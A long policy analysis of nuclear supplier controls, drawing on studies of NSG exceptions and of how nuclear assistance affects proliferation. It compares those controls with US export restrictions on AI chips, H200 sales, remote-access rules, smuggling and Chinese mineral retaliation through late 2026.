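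### How exceptions affect outsiders' willingness to comply

Members can offer an exception in exchange for restraint. India made promises on exports, inspections and testing, and received access to uranium and reactors. It has not tested a weapon since, though it had already stopped testing in 1998, seven years before the deal. Members could now cut off this trade if India breaks its promises. It is uncertain whether they would, since uranium exporters would lose a large customer and the members never promised to act together.

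Other states also learn from these exceptions. Saudi Arabia refused the gold standard for more than a decade and then got an agreement without it. India stayed outside the NPT for 40 years and got access to nuclear trade without giving up its weapons. A government considering whether to accept the suppliers' conditions could conclude that it should hold out, particularly if it is rich or strategically useful. A poor country with no powerful ally would learn that the rules apply mainly to countries like itself. That makes the complaint that the suppliers are a cartel more persuasive, and an outside supplier can use that complaint to defend a sale.

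Pakistan is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument. India received an exemption, while Pakistan failed to get one or to become a member. Pakistan still adopted export controls and told the NSG that it follows the guidelines, and the exemption for India did not provoke it into selling nuclear technology openly. But Pakistan was under heavy American pressure after the Khan affair, and it could still buy Chinese reactors, so it had less to resent than its diplomats claimed.

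The form of an exception probably matters as well. The exemption for India required consensus and came with a public list of commitments, which another outsider could try to match. The members later failed to turn that list into general criteria, so no outsider knows what it must do to get the same treatment. Chashma and the Saudi agreement each rest on one government's reading of a vague clause. Another member that wants to sell enrichment technology to a buyer without an Additional Protocol could use the American reading, and the United States would find it harder to object.

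Menton thinks parts of the Saudi agreement may be hard to copy, since bilateral safeguards make little sense for a country that buys from several suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* is more pessimistic and raises the question of whether the UAE and the next buyer will want the same terms. The UAE has the clearest grounds to ask for them. It gave up enrichment, accepted the protocol and built four reactors, and its agreement allows it to seek revision if a neighbour gets more generous terms from the United States. If it does, the United States will have to either refuse the partner that accepted its strictest conditions or release it from them.

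## What statistical studies find about supply and the spread of weapons

The dispute over Saudi enrichment partly depends on how much foreign nuclear help raises the chance that a country will build a bomb. Political scientists have tried to measure this by comparing most of the world's countries over several decades. They usually use "country-years", so Brazil in 1979 is one observation and Brazil in 1980 another. For each observation, they record what nuclear help the country had received, how rich and how threatened it was, and whether it started a weapons programme or acquired a weapon.

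The link between supply and the spread of nuclear weapons depends heavily on the kind of help. Countries that received help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design were much more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Researchers disagree about the effect of ordinary civil cooperation, and the most direct test of power reactors found no clear link.

### Help with enrichment, reprocessing and bomb design

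*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) studies the effects of "sensitive" nuclear assistance, while Kroenig's other work explains why states provide it. He counts a country as a recipient if another state helped it design or build a weapon, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce such material. He leaves out reactors, uranium mining and scientific exchanges.

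He finds twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000. Three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, acquired nuclear weapons in that period, as did six countries that had received no such help. With 156 countries in his main sample, that is about one in four recipients and about one in 24 of the others.

Recipients may also have been richer or more threatened than other countries. Kroenig therefore controlled for income, industrial capacity, rivalries, nuclear-armed allies, democracy and trade. He used a hazard model, which estimates how a factor changes the chance that a country without the bomb will acquire it in a given year. Sensitive help raised that chance by 711%, to about eight times its level without help. If a country's yearly chance was one in a thousand, help would raise its chance of getting the bomb within twenty years from about 2% to about 15%.

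The estimate is very imprecise. Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a little over twice the risk to about 28 times. He also tested the result by pairing observations of recipients with observations of similar countries that had received no help, which raised the estimate to about thirteen times. But the result depends on three countries, China, Israel and Pakistan. It remains statistically significant if he drops any one of them, but not if he drops any two. Kroenig reports this in a note and considers it unsurprising, because only one country would then have received help and acquired a weapon.

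Industrial capacity had an even larger effect. Countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the risk of countries without this capacity. Export controls on nuclear equipment can do little to limit industrial capacity, which tends to grow as countries develop.

### Civil cooperation

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argues that suppliers should worry about much more than enrichment plants. He examined civil nuclear cooperation agreements and found that even training scientists or providing reactors made countries more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them. A civil programme gives a country experts and experience, which make a weapons programme easier to start later. In his 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, he separated the agreements by type and found that those concerning nuclear power were also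 associated with a higher chance that a country would pursue weapons.

In Kroenig's model, by contrast, foreign help in building a research or power reactor was associated with a lower chance of acquiring the bomb, although the result was statistically significant only in some versions of the model. He suggests that the NPT's bargain may be working, with countries giving up the weapons option in return for civil technology. Kroenig was also one of four specialists who responded to Fuhrmann in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Correspondence*.

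Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements while Miller looked at nuclear energy programs, which may explain part of their disagreement. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Such agreements may still have provided training. They may also be a sign that a government was interested in nuclear technology for several reasons, including weapons.

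Another study by Fuhrmann, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), makes this second explanation more plausible. Using data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, he found that suppliers cooperated mostly for strategic reasons. If suppliers sign agreements to strengthen friends who face a common enemy, that enemy also gives those friends a reason to want the bomb. Civil agreements and weapons programmes would then occur together even if the agreements had no effect. Fuhrmann can control for known rivalries and disputes, but no data set fully records how threatened a government feels.

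The IAEA also runs technical cooperation projects for its members, some of them on the nuclear fuel cycle. Miller cites Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) for the finding that states receiving fuel-cycle aid were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell whether the aid encouraged them, because a government already considering weapons has more reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle than with, say, medical isotopes.

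Civil help may have a benefit that these studies miss. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) uses case studies to show that offers of nuclear technology persuaded states to join non-proliferation agreements, above all the NPT. Membership makes it harder for a state to decide later to build weapons. Kroenig found that NPT members were less likely to acquire the bomb, which fits her argument, though states that did not want the bomb were also the most willing to join. If Gibbons is right, a supplier that refused civil cooperation to reduce the risk Fuhrmann describes would also lose one way to get states to accept inspection.

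### Power reactors and the leverage of suppliers

Miller studied actual power programmes from 1954, when the first power reactor was connected to a grid, to 2000. In countries with a power reactor running or under construction, the chance of starting a weapons programme was 0.51% a year, compared with 0.20% elsewhere. These percentages represent only about four starts in 780 country-years and eleven in 5,418, so they are weak evidence that reactors lead to weapons programmes. When he counts only reactors already running, the chance is lower in countries with one (0.17%) than in those without (0.25%).

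He then ran nine statistical models with different measures of a power programme and different controls. In seven, countries with power programmes were less likely to seek weapons, but none of the nine showed an effect clearly different from zero. In the model that most supported the old fear that power programmes lead to weapons, a power programme raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40% after he controlled for wealth and industry. Industrial capacity made the odds about seven times as high.

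Miller acknowledges that with so few weapons programmes, his tests could miss a real effect. They are better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. He also compared the countries that ran weapons programmes after 1954, 17 by his main count. Four of the nine with nuclear power programmes acquired a weapon, as did three of the eight without.

Miller thinks a nuclear power programme makes a secret weapons programme politically harder, partly because other governments watch more closely, although it also trains people and can provide a cover story. He examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. For countries with power reactors running or under construction, American analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15% of assessments and overestimated it in 48%. For the other countries, the figures were 52% and 15%. The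 analysts were therefore more suspicious of countries with reactors but not much more accurate about them, and suspicion may be enough to bring pressure on a government. Countries that sought weapons while they had power programmes were under American sanctions in 29% of the years, compared with 9% for the others.

These countries also have more to lose. In 2017 only twelve countries made fuel rods for light-water reactors, while 31 had working power programmes. Eleven of the twelve belonged to the NSG, as did all five major reactor suppliers. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme, most said Taiwan had to accept, because reactors would soon provide half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden had set up its civil programme partly to prepare for a weapon, then found that it depended on American heavy water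 and later on American fuel.

Miller admits that Taiwan and Sweden are easy cases for his argument because they were friendly to the United States. Pressure failed elsewhere. India and Pakistan used civil programmes to justify plants that later produced weapons material, and the United States waived its sanctions on both when it had other priorities. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about the bomb.

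### Why the results are hard to interpret

Governments that want the bomb look for suppliers, which could create a strong statistical link between receiving help and getting the bomb even if the help made no difference. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 want the bomb, and a quarter of those will get it with or without help. Twelve of the 20 find a supplier, and three of them succeed. Two of the other eight also succeed. Of the 80 countries that don't want the bomb, four buy the same technology for their power stations. Three of the 16 countries that received help (19%) then have the bomb, compared with two of the 84 that did not (2%). Help appears to make getting the bomb almost eight times as likely, even though it had no effect in this example.

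Kroenig's best answer to this problem is a second model that includes only the 18 countries with weapons programmes. In the invented example, the effect would disappear in this comparison. In his data, it falls from about eight times the risk to a little over four times and remains statistically significant, though its 95% range begins only just above no effect. This suggests that the desire for weapons explains some of the original link but probably not all of it. But the 18 countries still differed in how badly they wanted a weapon, and suppliers may have preferred to help those most likely to succeed.

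The results also depend heavily on small decisions about classification. When Miller classifies North Korea as having had a power programme, the success rate rises from 44% to 50% for countries with such a programme and falls from 38% to 29% for those without. Either classification is defensible, because a consortium led by the United States started building a power reactor there in 2002 but stopped the next year. When Miller uses another scholar's list of weapons programmes, countries without power programmes succeed more often unless he reclassifies North Korea.

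Kroenig's list of recipients is also open to question. His text cites Egypt as a country that failed because suppliers kept refusing it, but his table shows France helping it with reprocessing from 1980. The list omits India, though American technology helped it build its first reprocessing plant, and adding it would strengthen his result. Extending the data past North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 would make that country look like another success for foreign help, because Pakistan began supplying it in 1997. But by the early 1990s the IAEA had already concluded that North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

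The most basic problem is that nobody can observe the same decades without the non-proliferation system. Miller thinks governments feared reactors, and that the resulting inspections, intelligence work and threats kept reactors from leading to bombs. If so, his finding of little or no effect describes reactors under those policies, and it is not a reason to drop the policies.

### Countries that build their own centrifuges

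R. Scott Kemp, a centrifuge specialist, doubts that suppliers matter as much as governments think. He argues that technology controls are failing to stop proliferation, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on his paper in *International Security*. He calls it "misguided" to believe that only a few advanced industrial countries could develop nuclear weapons without access to the international market.

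Kemp bases his argument on the history of centrifuge programmes. As Miller summarises it, a country with fairly modest technical skills could build and run gas centrifuges on its own, and most countries that did so escaped detection. Such a country needs no reactor, and its centrifuge plant gives off almost no signs outsiders could detect. Export controls might even encourage this route, since a government that buys nothing abroad is harder for foreign intelligence agencies to notice.

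Kemp's evidence is hard to reconcile with Kroenig's account of Iraq, which between 1981 and 1991 tried and failed to enrich uranium by several methods, including centrifuges, before it settled on an electromagnetic process. Engineers can learn a design from documents, but much of the skill comes from practice, and foreign technicians can teach it directly. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was working. Kemp's evidence shows that some countries can do without this help, but not that every government that wants a bomb could, because the countries that built centrifuges may have been unusually capable or patient. Libya's order for a complete plant suggests that some governments could not manage alone.

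If technical barriers are as low as Kemp thinks, governments should pay more attention to why states want weapons. Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, similarly recommends reducing a state's demand for weapons rather than its ability to make them, based on data from more than 8,000 country-years between 1945 and 2012. Whether a policy worked depended most on how it affected the target's sense of security, and the most common coercive measures were more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, adds that researchers who record only success or failure will miss cases where a policy backfires in this way.

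Kroenig draws the opposite lesson and wants scholars to focus less on which states want the bomb and more on which can build it. The two partly answer different questions. Kroenig compares countries that acquired weapons with those that did not, while Petrovics compares policies governments used against a target. A state may need outside help to build a bomb and also react badly to threats over it.

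### Does denial prevent weapons or delay them?

American and British officials hoped in the 1970s that export controls would slow Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. *Frustration and Delay*, Lisa Langdon Koch's 2019 article on supply-side controls, also focuses on delay. Delay is hard to measure because nobody knows when a country would have succeeded if suppliers had restricted exports less.

Delay can matter even if it does not change a government's mind. Suppose, in another invented example, that a country with a weapons programme has a 4% chance each year of completing a bomb and a 6% chance of giving up, perhaps because a new leader takes over or a rival becomes less threatening. About 40% of such programmes will eventually produce a bomb. If suppliers make the work harder and cut the yearly chance of success to 2%, while the chance of giving up stays at 6%, the share falls to 25%,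 only because there is more time for the country to give up for other reasons.

If the government never gives up, cutting its yearly chance of success from 4% to 2% doubles the average wait for a bomb from 25 years to 50, but the government still gets one eventually. The suppliers' policy slows the work as much as in the previous example, but here it only delays bombs, whereas there it prevented some. Its value therefore depends on how likely the government is to give up.

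For the same reason, people can draw opposite conclusions from Iraq. It spent ten years and many billions of dollars without making a bomb, and its defeat in 1991 then ended the programme, which supports the view that denial buys time. But Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon by then, and the war was mainly about Kuwait, so others can argue that denial does not decide the outcome. Pakistan is less encouraging for supporters of delay, because its government continued the programme through several changes of leader and assembled its first weapon in 1990, about 18 years after it started.

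In Kroenig's data, most countries that acquired nuclear weapons had no sensitive help, and nine of the twelve that received such help had no weapon by 2000, so help was neither necessary nor sufficient. But recipients still succeeded more often than other countries, as one would expect if help saves time. Miller similarly thinks that unilateral American sanctions have rarely made a government end a weapons programme already under way, but may have delayed the work long enough for leaders or circumstances to change.

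### What the results imply for members and outside suppliers

Neither Kroenig nor Miller includes NSG membership or the guidelines as a variable, so their estimates do not measure what the group achieved. Kroenig's list of transfers can still be sorted by whether the supplier belonged to the group.

| First sensitive help | Recipients | Suppliers | Suppliers' position | Weapon by 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
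| 1958–71 | China, Israel, Japan | Soviet Union, France | The NSG did not exist | China, Israel |
| 1974 | Pakistan | France, China | France attended from 1975, China was outside until 2004 | Pakistan |
| 1975–80 | Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt | France, Italy, West Germany | In the group by 1978 | None |
| 1984–97 | Iran, Algeria, Libya, North Korea | China, Pakistan | Outside the group | None |

After 1980 the list shows no member supplying a new recipient, and all four new recipients got their help from China or Pakistan. This is consistent with members becoming more careful while outsiders did not, but it does not prove that the guidelines caused the change. American pressure and the shock of India's test could explain much of it, as with the fall in plant sales that Gheorghe found. The list also counts only government transfers, which makes members look more restrained than their exporters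 were.

The three countries behind Kroenig's main estimate got most of their help from suppliers that the guidelines did not cover at the time. The Soviet Union and France gave their help before the group existed, and China was outside it. The main exception was France's unfinished plant at Chashma. His result is therefore the most relevant one for outside suppliers. It suggests that one outsider willing to sell enrichment technology or a bomb design can do a great deal of harm, even if every member refuses. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a member selling a safeguarded plant, since none of the four countries that first received help between 1975 and 1980 had acquired a weapon by 2000.

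Miller's finding about power reactors applies mainly to members. The leverage he describes comes from buyers' dependence on a few suppliers that would cut them off, nearly all of which are in the group. A buyer that got its reactor and fuel from an outsider with no such conditions would have less to fear, so the link between reactors and weapons could become stronger. Miller takes this possibility seriously because the American share of the market has shrunk. He even advises Washington not to demand the gold standard, because he thinks buyers would go to Russia and the United States would lose influence over them.

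Fuhrmann's results are harder to assign to one kind of supplier, because his agreements include many kinds. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, his doctoral dissertation, ran further statistical tests and found no significant support for the idea, suggested by some unusual cases, that new suppliers behave differently from established ones. This finding concerns civil cooperation, not sensitive assistance, and new suppliers are not always outside suppliers. It does suggest that new suppliers' reasons for signing civil agreements may be much the same as those of established suppliers.

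## What carries over to AI chips and chipmaking equipment

Nuclear suppliers have had the most influence over buyers that relied on a few foreign companies for reactors and fuel. AI developers rely on even fewer companies for their chips. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors working together for weeks or months. American companies design nearly all the best ones, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of both these chips and the machines that make them. It has done this without a treaty, an inspectorate or a supplier group like the NSG, and China has the world's second-largest economy and its own chip industry.

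### Who makes AI chips

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design chips but own no chip factories. They order most of their chips from TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures other companies' designs). TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that AI processors need, and Japanese companies make much of the other equipment and materials.

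Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use good on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies. Brazil and Pakistan could look elsewhere when a supplier refused them, but a chipmaker that cannot buy EUV machines from ASML has no alternative, because no other company makes them.

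The concentration also gives the United States power over foreign companies. Under American law, a foreign product can need an American licence if its maker used certain American technology or equipment, and TSMC uses a lot of both. The United States therefore has something like the veto that Britain and the Netherlands had over West German exports of centrifuges.

China can still make useful but less advanced chips. Huawei designs AI processors, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes them on older lithography machines, which takes more steps and creates more waste. Chip controls restrict what China can buy, while equipment controls are meant to keep it from becoming a supplier outside the export control system.

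### How the two control problems compare

| Feature | Nuclear technology | AI chips and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 48 governments in the NSG, with several makers of most items | One to three companies at many steps, in five places |
| Substitutes | Home-built centrifuges, parts bought separately | Weaker chips in larger numbers, rented computing power |
| Detectability | Large plants, and traces of nuclear material that inspectors can sample | Large data centres are easy to see, a few hundred chips are not |
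| Units shipped | Few reactors, each one well known | Hundreds of thousands of identical chips |
| Civilian demand | Power companies in about 30 countries, and industry for dual-use goods | Businesses and governments almost everywhere |
| Obsolescence | Reactors run for decades | Chips can fall two generations behind in about three years |
| Inspectorate | The IAEA | None |
| Agreed harm | Nearly all states reject the spread of nuclear weapons | No agreement on which users or uses are dangerous |

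A single AI chip is harmless, and the danger depends on how many chips a user can link together and what the user does with them. The same chips can run a shopping site or help design a weapon. American rules therefore rely mainly on the chip's performance, the number of chips and where the customer is headquartered. A licensing officer can ask whether a machine tool suits the factory that ordered it, but almost any company can give a believable reason for wanting computing power.

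The lack of agreement about what is harmful may be an even bigger obstacle. Parties to the NPT argue about who may enrich uranium, but they have all accepted that more nuclear-armed states would be dangerous. There is no similar agreement that it is dangerous for a Chinese company to train a language model, and a Malaysian data centre owner may regard that company as a normal customer. China's commerce ministry accuses Washington of having "generalized the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

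### The first American rules, and help from allies

The October 2022 rule required a licence to send China any chip above set levels of both computing power and connection speed, and officials would normally refuse one. Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that had slower connections. In October 2023 the United States dropped the connection speed test and added one for computing power relative to the chip's size. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, that stayed within the new limits.

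It is usually buyers who look for such gaps in the nuclear dual-use list, but here the supplier designed products to fit the gap, which was legal and very profitable.

The 2022 rule also covered chipmaking equipment, where American companies compete with Dutch and Japanese ones. Without similar controls in those countries, their companies could have taken the orders that American companies had to refuse. American officials had feared the same thing from France in 1974. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September with licence requirements for some of ASML's older lithography machines. The Dutch government was already withholding permission to send EUV machines to China. Belfield attributes the allies' cooperation to shared concern about Chinese capabilities and to their alliances with the United States. The long negotiation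 gave Chinese chipmakers time to stockpile, and they bought heavily before the new controls took full effect.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies would have nearly free access to advanced chips, most other countries would face limits on quantity, and countries under an American arms embargo would get none. The rule also covered the trained parameters of some advanced AI models. It resembled the NSG's approach more than the earlier rules did, because a company or government in the middle tier could get more chips by accepting security conditions. It also invited the complaint that the NSG has always faced, since it put countries on good terms with Washington in the middle tier even though they had broken no promise.

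The Trump administration shelved the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. As a result, nobody knows whether the conditions would have attracted governments or driven them to other suppliers.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement did not carry the controls

Advanced electronics already have a supplier group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. Its 42 member governments coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, including chips and the equipment to make them. The group decides by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block new controls. It had strong reason to do so after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and came under Western chip restrictions itself.

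Wassenaar would have been a poor fit for chip controls even if Russia were not a member. Its founding document says that it will not be directed against any state or group of states, whereas the American rules are aimed mainly at China. Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made, is not a member. Most members make no advanced chips or chipmaking machines, so requiring their agreement would mostly add delay.

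CoCom, a Cold War committee of American allies that restricted sales to communist countries, is a better precedent. Each member could veto another's exports. CoCom ended in 1994, and its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each government decide on its own exports.

Washington negotiated with two governments, Japan and the Netherlands, instead of 41, which avoided the problem of 1975, when the least willing supplier set the standard. But their arrangement has no published text, so it is hard to tell what each government promised. Washington also needed no one's approval when it relaxed its own rules.

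### Sales of the H200

The United States stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December, after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began judging applications case by case in January 2026.

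Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for shipping the chips to China. Shipments could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers or reduce the supply available to them. An independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, and the government charged a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. Buyers had to screen their own customers. Most of these conditions protect American buyers or raise revenue, and only the screening requirement deals directly with how anyone might use the chips. BIS approved ten Chinese companies. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

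China was then reluctant to accept the chips. The first deliveries reached the mainland only in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). American licences were understood to allow ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 chips each, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese import approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so American controls were no longer keeping these chips out of mainland data centres.

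The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of all Hopper chips, including the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be only $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. Nvidia may have booked many of the sales in other quarters or not yet booked them, or the figure may be too high.

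On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In early December 2026 American policy still allowed case-by-case sales, but China was admitting few chips and Nvidia had stopped sending them. This could change again because Jensen Huang, the strongest advocate of selling to China, returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November.

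Huang has long argued that the more chips Nvidia sells to Chinese companies, the more China will depend on American technology. Nuclear history gives him some support, since Taiwan gave in to American demands in 1977 largely because it needed American fuel. But Taiwan had accepted its dependence, while China limits chip imports partly to avoid it. China wants its companies to use Chinese processors where they can, especially to run models they have already trained. The nuclear suppliers never faced an important buyer that turned down their offers in order to build up its own industry.

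### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips can rent them by connecting to a data centre abroad. Until November 2026 this was mostly legal, because the chips never entered China. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented chips abroad provided 24% of China's AI computing power. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, the historian Chris Miller puts the share at a fifth and says it could have reached a third in 2027. Malaysia was the main location, though Tencent reportedly signed a $1.2 billion contract with a data centre in Japan.

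Renting computing power is a little like buying fuel from a "black box" enrichment plant. The customer gets the product but not the technology, and the supplier can stop the service. But unlike reactor fuel, which inspectors can account for, a trained AI model is something the customer can copy and keep even if the supplier later cuts off the service.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release, an unusual statement that suggests the Commerce Department did not want it. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or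 H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule also applies beyond the direct customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it covers subsidiaries of companies in restricted countries and customers that train models on their behalf. Linked data centres count as one. If a data centre's operator will not name its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Because the rule covers more than the item sold, it partly follows the principle behind full-scope safeguards.

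The NSG exempted existing contracts, but the chip rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence or drop those customers. This avoids an open-ended exception like the one China has used at Chashma, but it imposes sudden costs on companies in countries that had no part in making the rule. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that chips already installed can become subject to a licence requirement if their owner starts serving a restricted customer.

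BIS may also have trouble defending its authority. It had advised that renting out computing power was not an export and had supported a bill to extend its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill when the rule appeared.

Even perfect enforcement would not remove the full 24%. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and social media posts, and it allows Chinese companies to rent chips in smaller quantities. A company could apparently rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would not help much with training a very large model, which needs the chips to work together, but it could be enough to serve a model to customers.

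The first effects reached beyond Chinese customers. Nvidia stopped delivering advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Infostart's *Jensen Huang bőrdzsekije újra fénylik, de az Nvidia mozgástere egyre szűkül* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. It was unclear whether Nvidia had only paused these deliveries while it worked out how to comply. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

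### Smuggling and Chinese production

Estimates of AI chip smuggling vary widely because smugglers leave no sales records. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor or major source of supply, but it suggests that enforcement on the scale of nuclear licensing would be inadequate. American officials make fewer than 2,000 checks on dual-use exports a year, too few to cover several hundred thousand chips.

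Front companies can also place orders with a foundry. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese design company after analysts found a chip matching one of its orders inside a Huawei AI processor. The United States now presumes that advanced chips made for an unapproved designer are restricted, and the November rule leaves foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to rebut that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Enforcers have an advantage here because a front company that wants a leading-edge chip has to approach one of very few foundries, while the Khan network could divide its orders among many small workshops.

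Figures for Chinese production are just as uncertain. Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would be able to make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but that estimate is now well out of date. Counting chips is also misleading, because a Chinese chip may be much less powerful than an American one.

Prices are better evidence that China is short of computing power, because companies would hardly pay so much for Nvidia servers if Chinese chips met their needs. CNA reports that by the end of October, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times its price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow it to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than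 three million of a weaker Nvidia product that they can legally import.

But high prices for the H200 do not show that American controls caused the shortage, because Washington was licensing that chip for most of the year and China's own import limits kept supplies down. The Blackwell price reflects American policy more clearly. Neither price shows how much worse the shortage makes Chinese AI models, since developers can respond by using their chips more efficiently.

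Chris Miller thinks the controls have seriously held China back and that the November rule will widen the gap. The amount of computing power Chinese companies rented abroad supports his first claim. Whether the rule widens the gap depends on what happens to the chips in Malaysia once Chinese customers have to leave. American companies may take them over, or the owners may sell them to smugglers.

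### Retaliation

Few of the countries targeted by nuclear suppliers could hurt them much in return, but China can hurt the countries that restrict chip exports because it dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. It produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Both shares are higher than any nuclear supplier's share of the reactor market.

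In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to wider US chip controls. It restricted seven rare earth elements in April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, and more that October. The Straits Times article says these measures helped make Washington back down in the trade war. The two governments then agreed on a truce, and China suspended the mineral ban for a year.

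After the rule on remote access appeared, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. A week later it extended the suspension of the mineral ban, but only until 27 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the analyst Bonnie Glaser, who points out that general licensing requirements and a ban on exports for American military use remain. China can therefore bring the restrictions back quickly. It may have held off because it has more to lose from a broken truce. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes an economist who says Beijing's priority is to stop further American export controls.

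The possibility of Chinese retaliation makes American threats less convincing. China may respond to each new chip control by cutting off a mineral that American manufacturers need, so it has reason to doubt that Washington will tighten the controls further. The possibility of retaliation also ties chip policy to unrelated bargaining over tariffs. West Germany and France had no comparable way to retaliate when they resisted American pressure in the 1970s.

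### A Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes making the chip controls more like the nuclear system. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an International AI Agency had found to be following its safeguards. As the counterpart to the IAEA, the agency would set standards for training the most powerful models, share the benefits of AI and check that members were complying.

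He suggests four steps. First, producers would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. The second step is a chain of custody that makes the last recorded holder responsible if a chip disappears, with random audits of suppliers and data centres. Third, members would require security features on the chips. They would withhold chips from states outside the international agency only in the last step.

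The proposal needs active support from only five producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would cover very few goods, since the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield also argues that buyers cannot rely on stockpiles, because chips become outdated quickly. This gives suppliers continuing leverage over buyers, much like that of reactor fuel suppliers.

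The most useful idea Belfield borrows from the nuclear system is an offer open to every state. Current American controls depend mostly on where a company has its headquarters, which a Chinese company cannot change by behaving well. Under the agreement, even China could regain access by accepting safeguards. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all eventually accepted full inspection and joined the NSG, which would have been much less likely if suppliers had treated them as permanent adversaries.

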